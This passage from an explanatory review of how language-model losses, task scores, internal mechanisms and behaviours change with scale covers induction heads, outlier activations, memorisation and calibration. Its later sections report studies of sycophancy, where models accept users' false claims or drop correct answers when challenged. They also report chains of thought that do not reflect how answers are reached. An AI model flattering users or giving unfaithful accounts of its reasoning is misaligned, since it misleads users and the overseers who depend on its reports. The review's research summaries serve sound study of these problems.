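*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes predicting accuracy directly from the training budget. For models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training computation. If a model starts at 1 per cent accuracy and each tenfold increase in computation multiplies this negative logarithm by 0.6, its accuracy rises to 6, 19, 37 and then 55 per cent. A smooth law can thus produce a score that starts near zero and then appears to rise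 suddenly. Predicting accuracy directly avoids passing an error in the predicted loss on to a second formula, but it can't show whether a bad forecast came from the loss or from the conversion to accuracy.

### Probability on the wrong answers

A model's loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability it gives that answer, but whether it chooses that answer also depends on the probability it gives each wrong option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identify this as a major reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

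Imagine a question that asks for the capital of Turkey, with four cities as options. The table gives the probability that two invented models assign to each city as the next words, and each city's share of the total for the four:

| Option | Smaller model | Share | Larger model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankara (correct) | 0.010 | 40% | 0.020 | 33% |
| Istanbul | 0.006 | 24% | 0.030 | 50% |
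| Lima | 0.005 | 20% | 0.006 | 10% |
| Oslo | 0.004 | 16% | 0.004 | 7% |

The larger model gives Ankara twice as much probability as the smaller model does, so its loss on the correct answer is 0.69 nats lower. But it has learned even more strongly to associate Istanbul with Turkey, so it chooses Istanbul, and accuracy on the question falls from 1 to 0.

A continuous score doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score, summed over all four options, worsens from 0.48 to 0.71 because it is calculated from the options' shares, which also depend on the wrong options. Even the correct option's share isn't always enough to tell whether the model answers correctly. The model always chooses the correct option when that share is above 50 per cent and never does when it is below 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, the model is right if the other three options have 20 per cent each, but wrong if one of them has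 50 per cent.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training computation. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions when they scored the log-probability of the correct answer, but for only about 40 per cent when they scored the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlations again. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1.

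They argue that these fluctuations do not cancel when a researcher averages over questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the model's answer or have no effect on it. Bhagia and colleagues' results suggest that this problem is sometimes manageable. A curve fitted to small models reflects how those models usually divide probability among the wrong options. It can predict a larger model's accuracy well if the division stays similar, but it will probably fail if the larger model gives one wrong option much more probability than the small models did.

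Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability a model assigns to every answer option on every question. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which gives such forecasts some regularity to use. But for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues left the forecasts to later research.

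### How often a simple curve fits

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected 17. They counted a task as predictable if its scores were close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) qualified. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, had no trend or rose suddenly.

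CommonsenseQA was one of the tasks on which scores changed direction, but it was also one of the 17 tasks whose average score Gadre and colleagues found predictable. An average score can hide irregular changes on individual tasks, just as an average loss can hide changes in the loss on individual tokens.

The 39 per cent is specific to these models and tasks. Most of the models were small, and some tasks may have shown no trend because none of the models could do them yet. The percentage also depends on how closely the scores must fit a straight line. It is still a useful warning because the tasks came from well-known benchmarks and nobody had selected them for being irregular.

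Lourie and colleagues then looked at what could change a trend, including the text used to measure loss. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. The two groups had the same relationship between loss and HellaSwag scores when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared to do much better for a given loss when it was measured on computer code. RedPajama models may predict code better without being better at HellaSwag, which would make their scores look low for their loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training set looked better.

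Trends also differed between research groups. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those from DataDecide, a public set of models trained on many different datasets. The two projects had ten tasks in common, and three of them behaved differently:

| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changed direction | Improved predictably |
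| BoolQ | Improved | No visible trend |
| MMLU | Improved | Improved, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

Some of these differences have simple explanations. Gadre and colleagues used fewer answer options for CommonsenseQA. On BoolQ, the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show.

The format of the questions probably also explains some of the irregularity. Held and colleagues found that MMLU loss followed computation more closely when they scored the full text of the answer along with its letter. Bhagia and colleagues left out the letters and compared losses on the full answers, because models with fewer than several billion parameters generally can't handle the letter format. A small model might therefore seem to lack knowledge that it would show in another format. But format can't explain why changing the validation text reverses a comparison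 between two training sets, since the questions stay the same.

Observational scaling laws use models that developers have already released, so researchers don't have to train a ladder of models. Researchers infer a few underlying variables from the models' benchmark scores and use those variables to predict other scores. The method resembles Ziems and colleagues' comparison of 35 open models, and it lets researchers study more and larger models. However, the models usually differ in training data, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found has a large effect on task loss.

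### Forecasts from past scores and token losses

Two models with the same average loss may have very different losses on individual tokens. If a task depends on tokens that only one of them predicts well, that model should do better.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether these details help to predict scores. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the records of 144 training runs and their accuracy on 66 tasks. NeuNeu uses a model's accuracy so far, the amount of computation between tests, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text. It predicts the model's accuracy later in training, with a range of uncertainty.

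After the first 20 per cent of a run, NeuNeu predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A logistic curve, the S-shaped kind that Bhagia and colleagues used, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true average loss at each later point. NeuNeu also correctly predicted which of two models would have the better final score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for the logistic curve.

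But most of that improvement may have little to do with token losses. Hu and colleagues also trained a version that used only past accuracy and a version that used past accuracy with average probabilities. They report errors for nine separate tasks and for the MMLU subjects combined, and these are the averages of those ten figures:

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve, with the true average loss | 3.56 |
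| Past accuracy with average probabilities | 2.77 |
| Past accuracy only | 2.12 |
| Past accuracy with token probabilities (NeuNeu) | 1.81 |

Past accuracy alone accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement over the logistic curve. Adding token probabilities cut the remaining error by about 15 per cent and helped on all ten. This is reasonable evidence that averaging discards useful information, but the benefit is much smaller than the headline 44 per cent. Adding average probabilities made the forecasts worse on eight of the ten. Adding an average can't remove information the network already had, so this result probably reflects how the network learned to use the extra input.

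The comparison also favours NeuNeu because NeuNeu is given a particular model's scores so far, while the logistic curve relies on a relationship fitted to other models. This matters most when the new model differs from those used to fit the curve. On Pythia models and on a model that combines attention with recurrent layers, the logistic curve's error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. Different training data may partly explain the larger error.

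NeuNeu forecasts the rest of a training run that has already begun, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' method can forecast a model's task scores before training starts. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large run needs the earlier forecast. NeuNeu's ranges were fairly reliable, since those meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes contained 77.6 per cent.

### Comparing designs without forecasting scores

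A developer can use the link between loss and capability to compare two model designs without predicting any particular score. If both designs learn from the same data, and models with equal loss have equal abilities, then the better design is the one that reaches each loss with less computation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), whose first author is also Lourie, recommends this approach and calls the link the "perplexity–capability correspondence".

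The paper tests it by comparing two Transformer designs. One places its normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, before each main component, and the other places them after. On several tasks that small models can do, including ARC-Easy, both designs fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss, so loss was a fair basis for comparing them at the sizes tested.

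Choosing a design for much larger models was harder. According to the best estimate, normalization before each component worked better across the range of sizes tested. The other design eventually came out ahead when the researchers extrapolated with a separate irreducible loss for each design, but not when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. Small models give very uncertain estimates of irreducible loss, so comparing the designs near the sizes the researchers had trained gave more reliable evidence.

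Predicting task scores from loss doesn't work for choosing training data, because changing the data changes which abilities go with a given loss, so developers have to measure task performance directly. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that small models are currently of limited use for predicting the results of such choices at large scale, since neither general loss nor the available scaling laws for task scores are reliable enough.

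## Internal structures measured across training and scale

Loss and task scores measure how well a model predicts text or answers questions, but not how it does so. To find out, researchers examine a network's internals, such as its attention heads and the numbers passed between its layers, at many points in training or in models of several sizes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the emerging theory of neural networks mainly describes coarse aggregate statistics, and they expect the study of individual mechanisms to complement it. So far, only one mechanism has a well-documented effect on the loss curve.

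### How an induction head continues a repeated phrase

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the same text. Suppose a text begins "Ada Okoro phoned. Later Ada", and treat each word as one token. Predicting "Okoro" takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the position after it. The position of "Okoro" now holds a record that "Ada" came just before.
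2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. The best match is at "Okoro", so that position gets most of the head's attention. This second head is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies "Okoro" into the prediction, which raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including a name absent from the training text. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens, where neither grammar nor word frequency helps predict the next token.

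A standard one-layer Transformer can't have induction heads, because an attention head compares two positions using only what each contains. Without an earlier layer, the position of "Okoro" contains nothing about "Ada".

### A bump in the training curve

A model that learns from its context should predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. They tracked 34 models during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

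In models with more than one layer, the difference between the two losses grew abruptly between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (In the smallest models the change came a little earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens.) Induction heads formed over the same period, which for a large model is 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training.

The change appears in the aggregate loss as a small bump, which is Olsson and colleagues' term for a short period when the loss falls more steeply than before or after. Most new abilities are useful too rarely to visibly change the aggregate loss, but induction heads help predict repeated names and phrases, which occur in almost every long text. If Michaud and colleagues' quanta are circuits, the induction head is an unusually useful quantum.

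Even during this bump, the models' predictions improved on some tokens and worsened on others. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when it reappeared. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", and the rule that helps with repetition causes errors when the text breaks the pattern.

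A plot of final loss against model size doesn't show the bump, because every model with at least two layers passes through it early in training. The 0.4-nat difference was also about the same for small and large models. Larger models had a lower loss throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

### Whether induction heads cause learning from context

Two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning to combine its layers for the first time, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Timing is especially weak evidence for their large models, which they saved only about 15 times, at intervals that doubled. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so it would contain only one or two checkpoints.

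A better test changed the design of the network. In a Transformer, each position has a "key", a list of numbers that attention heads use to decide whether the position is relevant. Olsson and colleagues mixed each key with the one before it:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at (j − 1)

The network learned a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. The mixed key carries information about the previous token, so an induction head needs only one layer. With this change, one-layer networks showed the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer networks never showed, and two-layer networks showed it earlier than usual.

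Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads from trained models, one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all the learning from context came from induction heads. This is strong causal evidence, but only for those models. When a network also has MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, removing a head can disrupt those layers in ways that are hard to interpret. They did not run the full set of removals on their large models because the computation required grows faster than model size.

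*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar change on an artificial task in which a network must label an item using labelled examples in its context. The network first learned to limit its guesses to the two of five possible labels that appeared in the context, and choosing between them at random gives a loss of 0.69 nats. The loss then dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. Blocking the first layer's direct contribution to the output of the trained network lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent, so the network no longer depended on that route, as it had earlier in training.

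The evidence for large language models remains suggestive. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-token test but also did more than copy. One was active on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the type of each word, and it gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Induction heads may therefore plausibly help models learn from few-shot prompts, but a few examples can't establish how much of that ability these heads explain.

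### The lump at one layer

Kaplan and colleagues' compute curve has a lump at about 10⁻⁵ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, where the best network changes from one layer to two. The change from one layer to two also matters in their plot of loss against parameters, where networks of very different depths fell on one line, except those with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of depth to width.

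Olsson and colleagues call it "quite plausible" that one-layer networks follow a different scaling law because these networks have no induction heads, but they did not test the idea. They also do not mention the lump, so linking it to induction heads is an inference, though a natural one.

The timing of the lump roughly matches when induction heads form. The plot shows the computation that small-batch training would have needed, and Kaplan and colleagues' adjustment formula implies that the actual runs had used about five times as much by that point. With that much computation, a two-layer network with a width of 128 and about 390,000 parameters would have processed some 2 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues' small models formed induction heads at 1 to 3 billion tokens. However, a second layer also allows many other computations. Training one-layer networks of several sizes with the mixed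 keys would separate the explanations. If induction heads are responsible, the lump should shrink or disappear.

Kaplan and colleagues reasonably left one-layer networks out of their fit, since nobody wanted to forecast the loss of such networks. But if the inference is right, they excluded the only part of their curve where a change of mechanism was visible.

### Outlier activations

A structural change can also leave the ordinary loss curve smooth and appear only when someone alters the network. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found such a case while trying to run large models in less memory. They stored numbers as 8-bit integers from −127 to 127 instead of using the usual 16 or 32 bits.

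The simplest method divides the largest value in a table of numbers into 127 equal steps. If the largest value is 3, each step is 0.024, and a value of 0.2 is stored with little error. If the largest value is 60, each step is 0.47, and 0.2 rounds to zero. A few very large values can therefore make all the others much less precise.

At each layer, a Transformer represents a token as a list of numbers. In large Transformers, the numbers in a few fixed places on that list were up to 20 times as large as those elsewhere. These outliers first appeared in about a quarter of the layers, then spread as models grew. At about 6.7 billion parameters, they affected every layer and 75 per cent of token positions, and a single text contained about 150,000 of them, all in the same six places. Setting those six places to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 per cent, while removing the same number of places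 at random raised it by about 0.1 per cent.

The perplexities below are for one family of models on C4. The last column is for Dettmers and colleagues' own method, which keeps the outliers in 16 bits and stores the rest in 8:

| Parameters | Full precision | Simple 8-bit rounding | Outliers kept in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 15.93 |
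| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 12.45 |

At full precision, perplexity falls steadily as models grow. After simple rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model has higher perplexity than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Rounding raises the loss by 0.09 nats at 6.7 billion parameters and by 0.43 nats at 13 billion. A reader who saw only the full-precision results would have no reason to expect this. However, the increase in loss is an imperfect measure of outliers, because rounding also badly damaged the smallest model.

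The spread of the outliers to all layers looks like a jump when plotted against the number of parameters, but Dettmers and colleagues found a gradual rise when it was plotted against perplexity. Within a family of models trained the same way, perplexity falls steadily as parameters increase, so changing the axis can stretch a curve but can't turn a real break into a slope. The choice of axis matters more when models differ in their data or length of training, because two models of similar size can then have quite different perplexities, and a jump between them may only mean that one had learned more.

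This agrees with Xia and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes behave alike when their perplexity is equal. It also means the aggregate loss could help forecast the outliers, once researchers knew to look for them. But some jumps remain when results are plotted against loss, as in Du and colleagues' exam scores.

### Beliefs in a small Transformer

Internal structure can also improve as gradually as the loss does. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained Transformers with about 142,000 parameters on letters produced by a hidden process. The process moves at random among three states and emits A, B or C, and the network receives only the letters. The best possible predictor would track the probability of each state, updating all three probabilities with each new letter. Farrugia-Roberts calls the three probabilities together a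 belief.

Earlier research had found that Transformers trained on this task represent such beliefs internally. Farrugia-Roberts measured how accurately they do so by fitting a probe, a linear formula that converts the network's final-layer activations into the three probabilities, and comparing its output with the correct probabilities. In 16 networks trained for 10 million steps each, the probe's error and the reducible loss both fell roughly along power laws. The representation became more accurate steadily and did not appear suddenly the way induction heads do.

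Training continued to 100 million steps for one network. Its probe error kept falling for about 30 million steps, then rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a network of limited size can't represent the ideal beliefs exactly, so it settles on an approximation and may pass closer to the ideal on the way. For example, if the ideal is at 1 on a line and the network moves from 5 to 3, 1 and finally 0, its squared error goes from 16 to 4, 0 and then 1.

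This explanation came after the turn was observed, although Farrugia-Roberts used it to predict the levelling-off before it appeared. A simplified version did not fit the measured curve. The evidence for the turn comes from a single run. The comparison of probe error with loss covers only the first 10 million steps, before the turn, so it doesn't establish that predictions kept improving while the beliefs became less accurate. The experiment also doesn't show that sharper beliefs caused the lower loss, and it varied only the length of training, not the size of the network.

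Another line of research looks for stages of development in the geometry of the loss, meaning how the loss varies as the network's parameters change. At some parameter settings, called degenerate, many combinations of parameters can change with almost no effect on the loss. For example, if a network's output depends on two parameters only through their product, doubling one and halving the other leaves the loss unchanged. Two settings with the same loss can differ greatly in how freely their parameters can change in this way, so the geometry contains information that the loss value does not.

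Farrugia-Roberts lists *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), by Hoogland and colleagues, among studies of phase transitions in language modelling. Farrugia-Roberts, a co-author, considers the approach promising but writes that the effect of scale on how internal structure forms remains under-explored. Finding stages in one model's training would not show that larger models go through different ones.

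### Law, science, mathematics and code

Anderson (2026) claims in *The Geometry of Thought* that scale reorganises how a model represents some subjects but not others. The claim is based on two Llama assistants, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anderson recorded the final layer's activations at each token as both models wrote step-by-step answers to problems in four subjects.

One measure counts how many independent directions account for 95 per cent of the variation in a set of activations. The global count compares different problems, and the local count compares the tokens within one answer. Anderson reports the global count and its ratio to the local one. Dividing the first by the second gives the local counts in the last column:

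| Subject | Problems | Global count, 8B → 70B | Ratio, 8B → 70B | Implied local count, 8B → 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | 9.82 → 0.98 | 51 → 280 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | 4.65 → 1.03 | 51 → 228 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | 9.82 → 9.82 | 51 → 51 |
| Code | 164 | 115 → 92 | 1.12 → 1.10 | 103 → 84 |

Anderson concludes that legal reasoning "crystallises" into a simpler form in the larger model, while science and mathematics do not change. The measurements are weak evidence for this. A global count of 501 occurs three times, across different subjects and models of different widths, and an implied local count of 51 occurs four times. The most likely explanation is that the software stopped counting at about 500 directions globally and 50 locally. If so, mathematics may have changed without the measure detecting it, and the tenfold fall in the ratio for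 law would come largely from lifting the local limit. Anderson's discussion also gives the smaller model's ratio for law as about 1.1, which would mean the ratio barely fell.

The global count has two further limitations. Anderson calculated it from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. It also can't exceed the number of problems minus one, so a set of 164 coding problems will tend to look simpler than a set of 5,000 legal ones.

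Alignment, a separate and more informative measure, is how similar the overall change in activations is from one answer to another. A value of 1 means that activations move in the same direction for every answer. Alignment rose by 0.22 for law, 0.18 for code and 0.15 for science, and the confidence intervals for all three exclude zero, so science did change. Alignment did not rise for mathematics, but it was already about 0.95 in the smaller model and had little room to increase.

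Anderson acknowledges that two sizes can't distinguish a sudden transition from a gradual one. The two models also differ in Llama version (3 and 3.1) as well as size. The idea that scale affects subjects differently is reasonable, and Held and colleagues' losses by subject support a version of it. Testing it on internal representations would require models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, equal numbers of problems, and no limit on the counts.

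### Circuits that persist across training and size

The best evidence against frequent reorganisation comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints over 300 billion training tokens. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". The other three tasks were choosing a pronoun to match a name, choosing a verb to match its subject, and completing a range of years with an end year later than the start year.

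To find a circuit, they estimated how much each connection in the network affected the answer and kept the most important ones. To test it, they swapped the names in the sentence, so that "John" became the right answer, and fed the signals from this altered sentence into every connection outside the circuit. If the model still preferred "Mary", the circuit was largely responsible for the answer. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

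The same types of head appeared at similar points in training, whatever the model's size. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues. Heads that copy the correct name into the answer formed between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on the name task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner. On the name task, the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

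"Similar points" is approximate, because the checkpoints are far apart at this stage of training. Pythia has checkpoints at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 and 8.4 billion tokens, so two models could change at token counts that differ by nearly a factor of two and still appear to change at the same time.

A circuit's parts could still change after it had formed. An attention head might do a job at one checkpoint and do it weakly or not at all later, while other heads took over. According to Tigges and colleagues, the overall algorithm stayed the same and was similar in models of very different sizes, though larger models used more components. This suggests that an analysis of a small model can remain useful for a larger one, at least on tasks like these.

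The choice of tasks limits how far that result extends. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that even small models can do, and all but the smallest model performed about equally well, so the tasks can't reveal a mechanism that only large models have. They also left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because of the compute required. Since the strongest evidence about induction heads also comes from small models, researchers know much less about circuits in the larger models that people use. With a threshold of 80 per cent, up to a fifth of a model's performance on a task may also depend on parts outside the circuit.

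The changing heads also show that a model can reorganise internally without behaving differently. In the task with years, heads that find the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", gradually did this less as training continued, but the models' performance did not fall. A researcher who tracked only those heads might have predicted a decline.

Two mechanisms can also give the same answer on every familiar example but different answers on other inputs, like the two grammar rules in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Finding a change in mechanism is therefore a reason to test the model on inputs where the old and new mechanisms would differ.

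## Behavioural tests of base models and assistants

A mechanism inside a network matters to users only if it affects what the assistant writes, and aggregate loss is a poor guide to that. The loss measures how well a base model predicts existing text, but an assistant writes new text, usually after post-training on a different objective. Two assistants built from the same base model can behave very differently despite sharing its pretraining loss.

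Prediction and generation can scale differently even without post-training. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks learned to predict the digits of each step in recorded sequences, and their next-token loss fell with network size along a clean power law. Hägele and colleagues then made each network continue from its own previous steps. In larger networks, the average error shrank quickly, but the scatter around that average shrank much more slowly. The loss curve did not show this because it measured only predictions made from recorded positions.

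### Verbatim memorisation

Scaling laws describe loss on new text, so they don't show how much of its training text a model can recite. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured this in GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training data, the Pile. They counted the passage as memorised if the model, choosing the most likely token each time, produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

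The memorised share rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 6 points per doubling. To test whether the larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

They had deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile. In a random sample with 950-token prompts, the largest model completed 7 per cent of the passages and the smallest completed 4 per cent.

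Training data had an even larger effect in some comparisons. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Meta had trained the OPT model on a collection that overlapped with the Pile but had duplicates removed, so either the removal of duplicates or the different text could explain this. A cleaner comparison used models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4. Removing exact repeats from the training data cut the memorised share from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for passages that occurred fewer than 35 times.

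*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates how much language models can memorise and predicts total memorisation at different text lengths with an average error of 1.7 per cent. Memorisation may therefore be predictable when researchers measure it directly. The paper does not show how often an assistant from 2026 repeats its training text to users.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that it increased with size in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues repeated the test on PaLM in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). In the test, a user states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model for its own view. Agreement rose by 19.8 per cent from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters,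 and by another 10.0 per cent at 540 billion. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions raised agreement by 26.0 per cent, more than the increase in size to 62 billion parameters did.

They suggest that larger models may simply be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. The trend also may not hold for every base model. A 2023 rerun of one of Perez and colleagues' tests found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models (cited in Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*).

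Wei, Huang and colleagues gave PaLM's instruction-trained versions a short extra stage of post-training, using examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. This reduced the models' agreement with users by 4.7 to 10.0 per cent. The researchers also tested false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, models that rejected these sums when asked directly tended to accept them if the user did. The training corrected this in the larger models, which then rejected the sums whatever the user thought, but the 8-billion-parameter model accepted them every time.

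Yao and colleagues followed 13 open checkpoints from five lineages, mostly from 2024 and with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, from base model to released assistant. They separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far a suggestion moved it:

lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 50 per cent and a wrong answer 20 per cent, a difference of 0.92 in natural log probability. An assistant gives them 95 and 1 per cent, a difference of 4.55. If suggesting the wrong answer reduces both differences by 2, only the base model switches to it. The assistant looks more resistant, although the suggestion shifted both models by the same amount.

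The base models already responded more strongly to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. In real assistants, the difference was about two to twenty times larger. Across ten such comparisons between types of suggestion, repeated for different models and datasets, the assistant and the base model responded more strongly to the same type in 196 of 200 cases.

Yao and colleagues also tested objections made after a model had answered, replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Released assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers in the fifth with the smallest leads, and still gave up 6 to 52 per cent in the fifth with the largest. Base models mostly gave up 20 per cent or less. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, the post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of questions they had answered correctly. The same suggestion had changed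 only 12 to 52 per cent of answers when it came before the question.

Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving way to objections comes from post-training. The second conclusion is less certain when the objection names an alternative answer, because the Llama 3.1 base model also switched on about half the questions. In another test of models with up to 72 billion parameters, size had little effect on how firm base models were, and post-training made models firmer at every size. The experiments record only the first letter of an answer, so the results may not apply to assistants that reason before answering.

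Newer tests cover other forms of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one that measures how quickly a model changes position under sustained pressure and another that measures excessive validation of a user's self-image. A model could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Calibration and declining to answer

Researchers chose to study memorisation and sycophancy because these behaviours are unwelcome, much as entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks on which larger models score worse. Calibration is a useful counterexample because pretraining directly rewards it. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent.

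Suppose that a model is right on 70 per cent of a set of two-option questions but always gives its chosen option a probability of 90 per cent. Its mean loss is

−0.7 × ln 0.9 − 0.3 × ln 0.1 = 0.76 nats.

Lowering that probability to 70 per cent reduces the loss to 0.61 nats without changing any answers. This is a good reason to expect larger base models, which reach a lower loss, to be better calibrated on ordinary text, although loss can also fall because a model knows more.

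Yao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found base models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-trained models less so. Consistent with this, the released assistants in their own results had a median probability for their chosen answer of between 89 and almost 100 per cent, well above their accuracy. Post-training can undo an improvement in calibration that came with lower pretraining loss.

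An assistant can also decline to answer, which accuracy alone does not capture. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that earlier models often avoided questions, while larger models with more post-training more often gave plausible but wrong answers. An invented case shows how this can happen while accuracy improves:

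| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Later model | 60 | 35 | 5 | 63% |

The later model answers 20 more questions correctly, but any answer it gives is slightly less likely to be correct. Zhou and colleagues also found that models did better on questions people find easy, but still got some of them wrong.

The paper's title mentions both size and instruction-following, but its comparison of earlier and later models does not separate their effects. A developer can train two models of the same size to decline to answer more or less often, so the result is not a scaling law for reliability. The paper also predates the assistants of 2025 and 2026.

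### Whether written reasoning affects the answer

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reaches its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut its reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed.

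On algebra problems, the written reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, so most of those answers were probably fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over answering directly, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning did not come just from the extra computation before the answer.

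Lanham and colleagues reported that larger models were less faithful on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that, among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, measured faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. It also reports that the measure is flawed, because a small model that nearly always chooses option A gives the same answer with or without its reasoning and so looks unfaithful. Correcting for such preferences made the less capable models look much more faithful.

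Even with the correction, the test has another problem at larger sizes, because a capable model may be able to answer without the written reasoning, just as an adult can add 7 and 5 without written working. If the adult did write out the working, it could still be an accurate account of the sum. The test measures whether a model depends on its written reasoning, which is only part of whether that reasoning is honest or complete.

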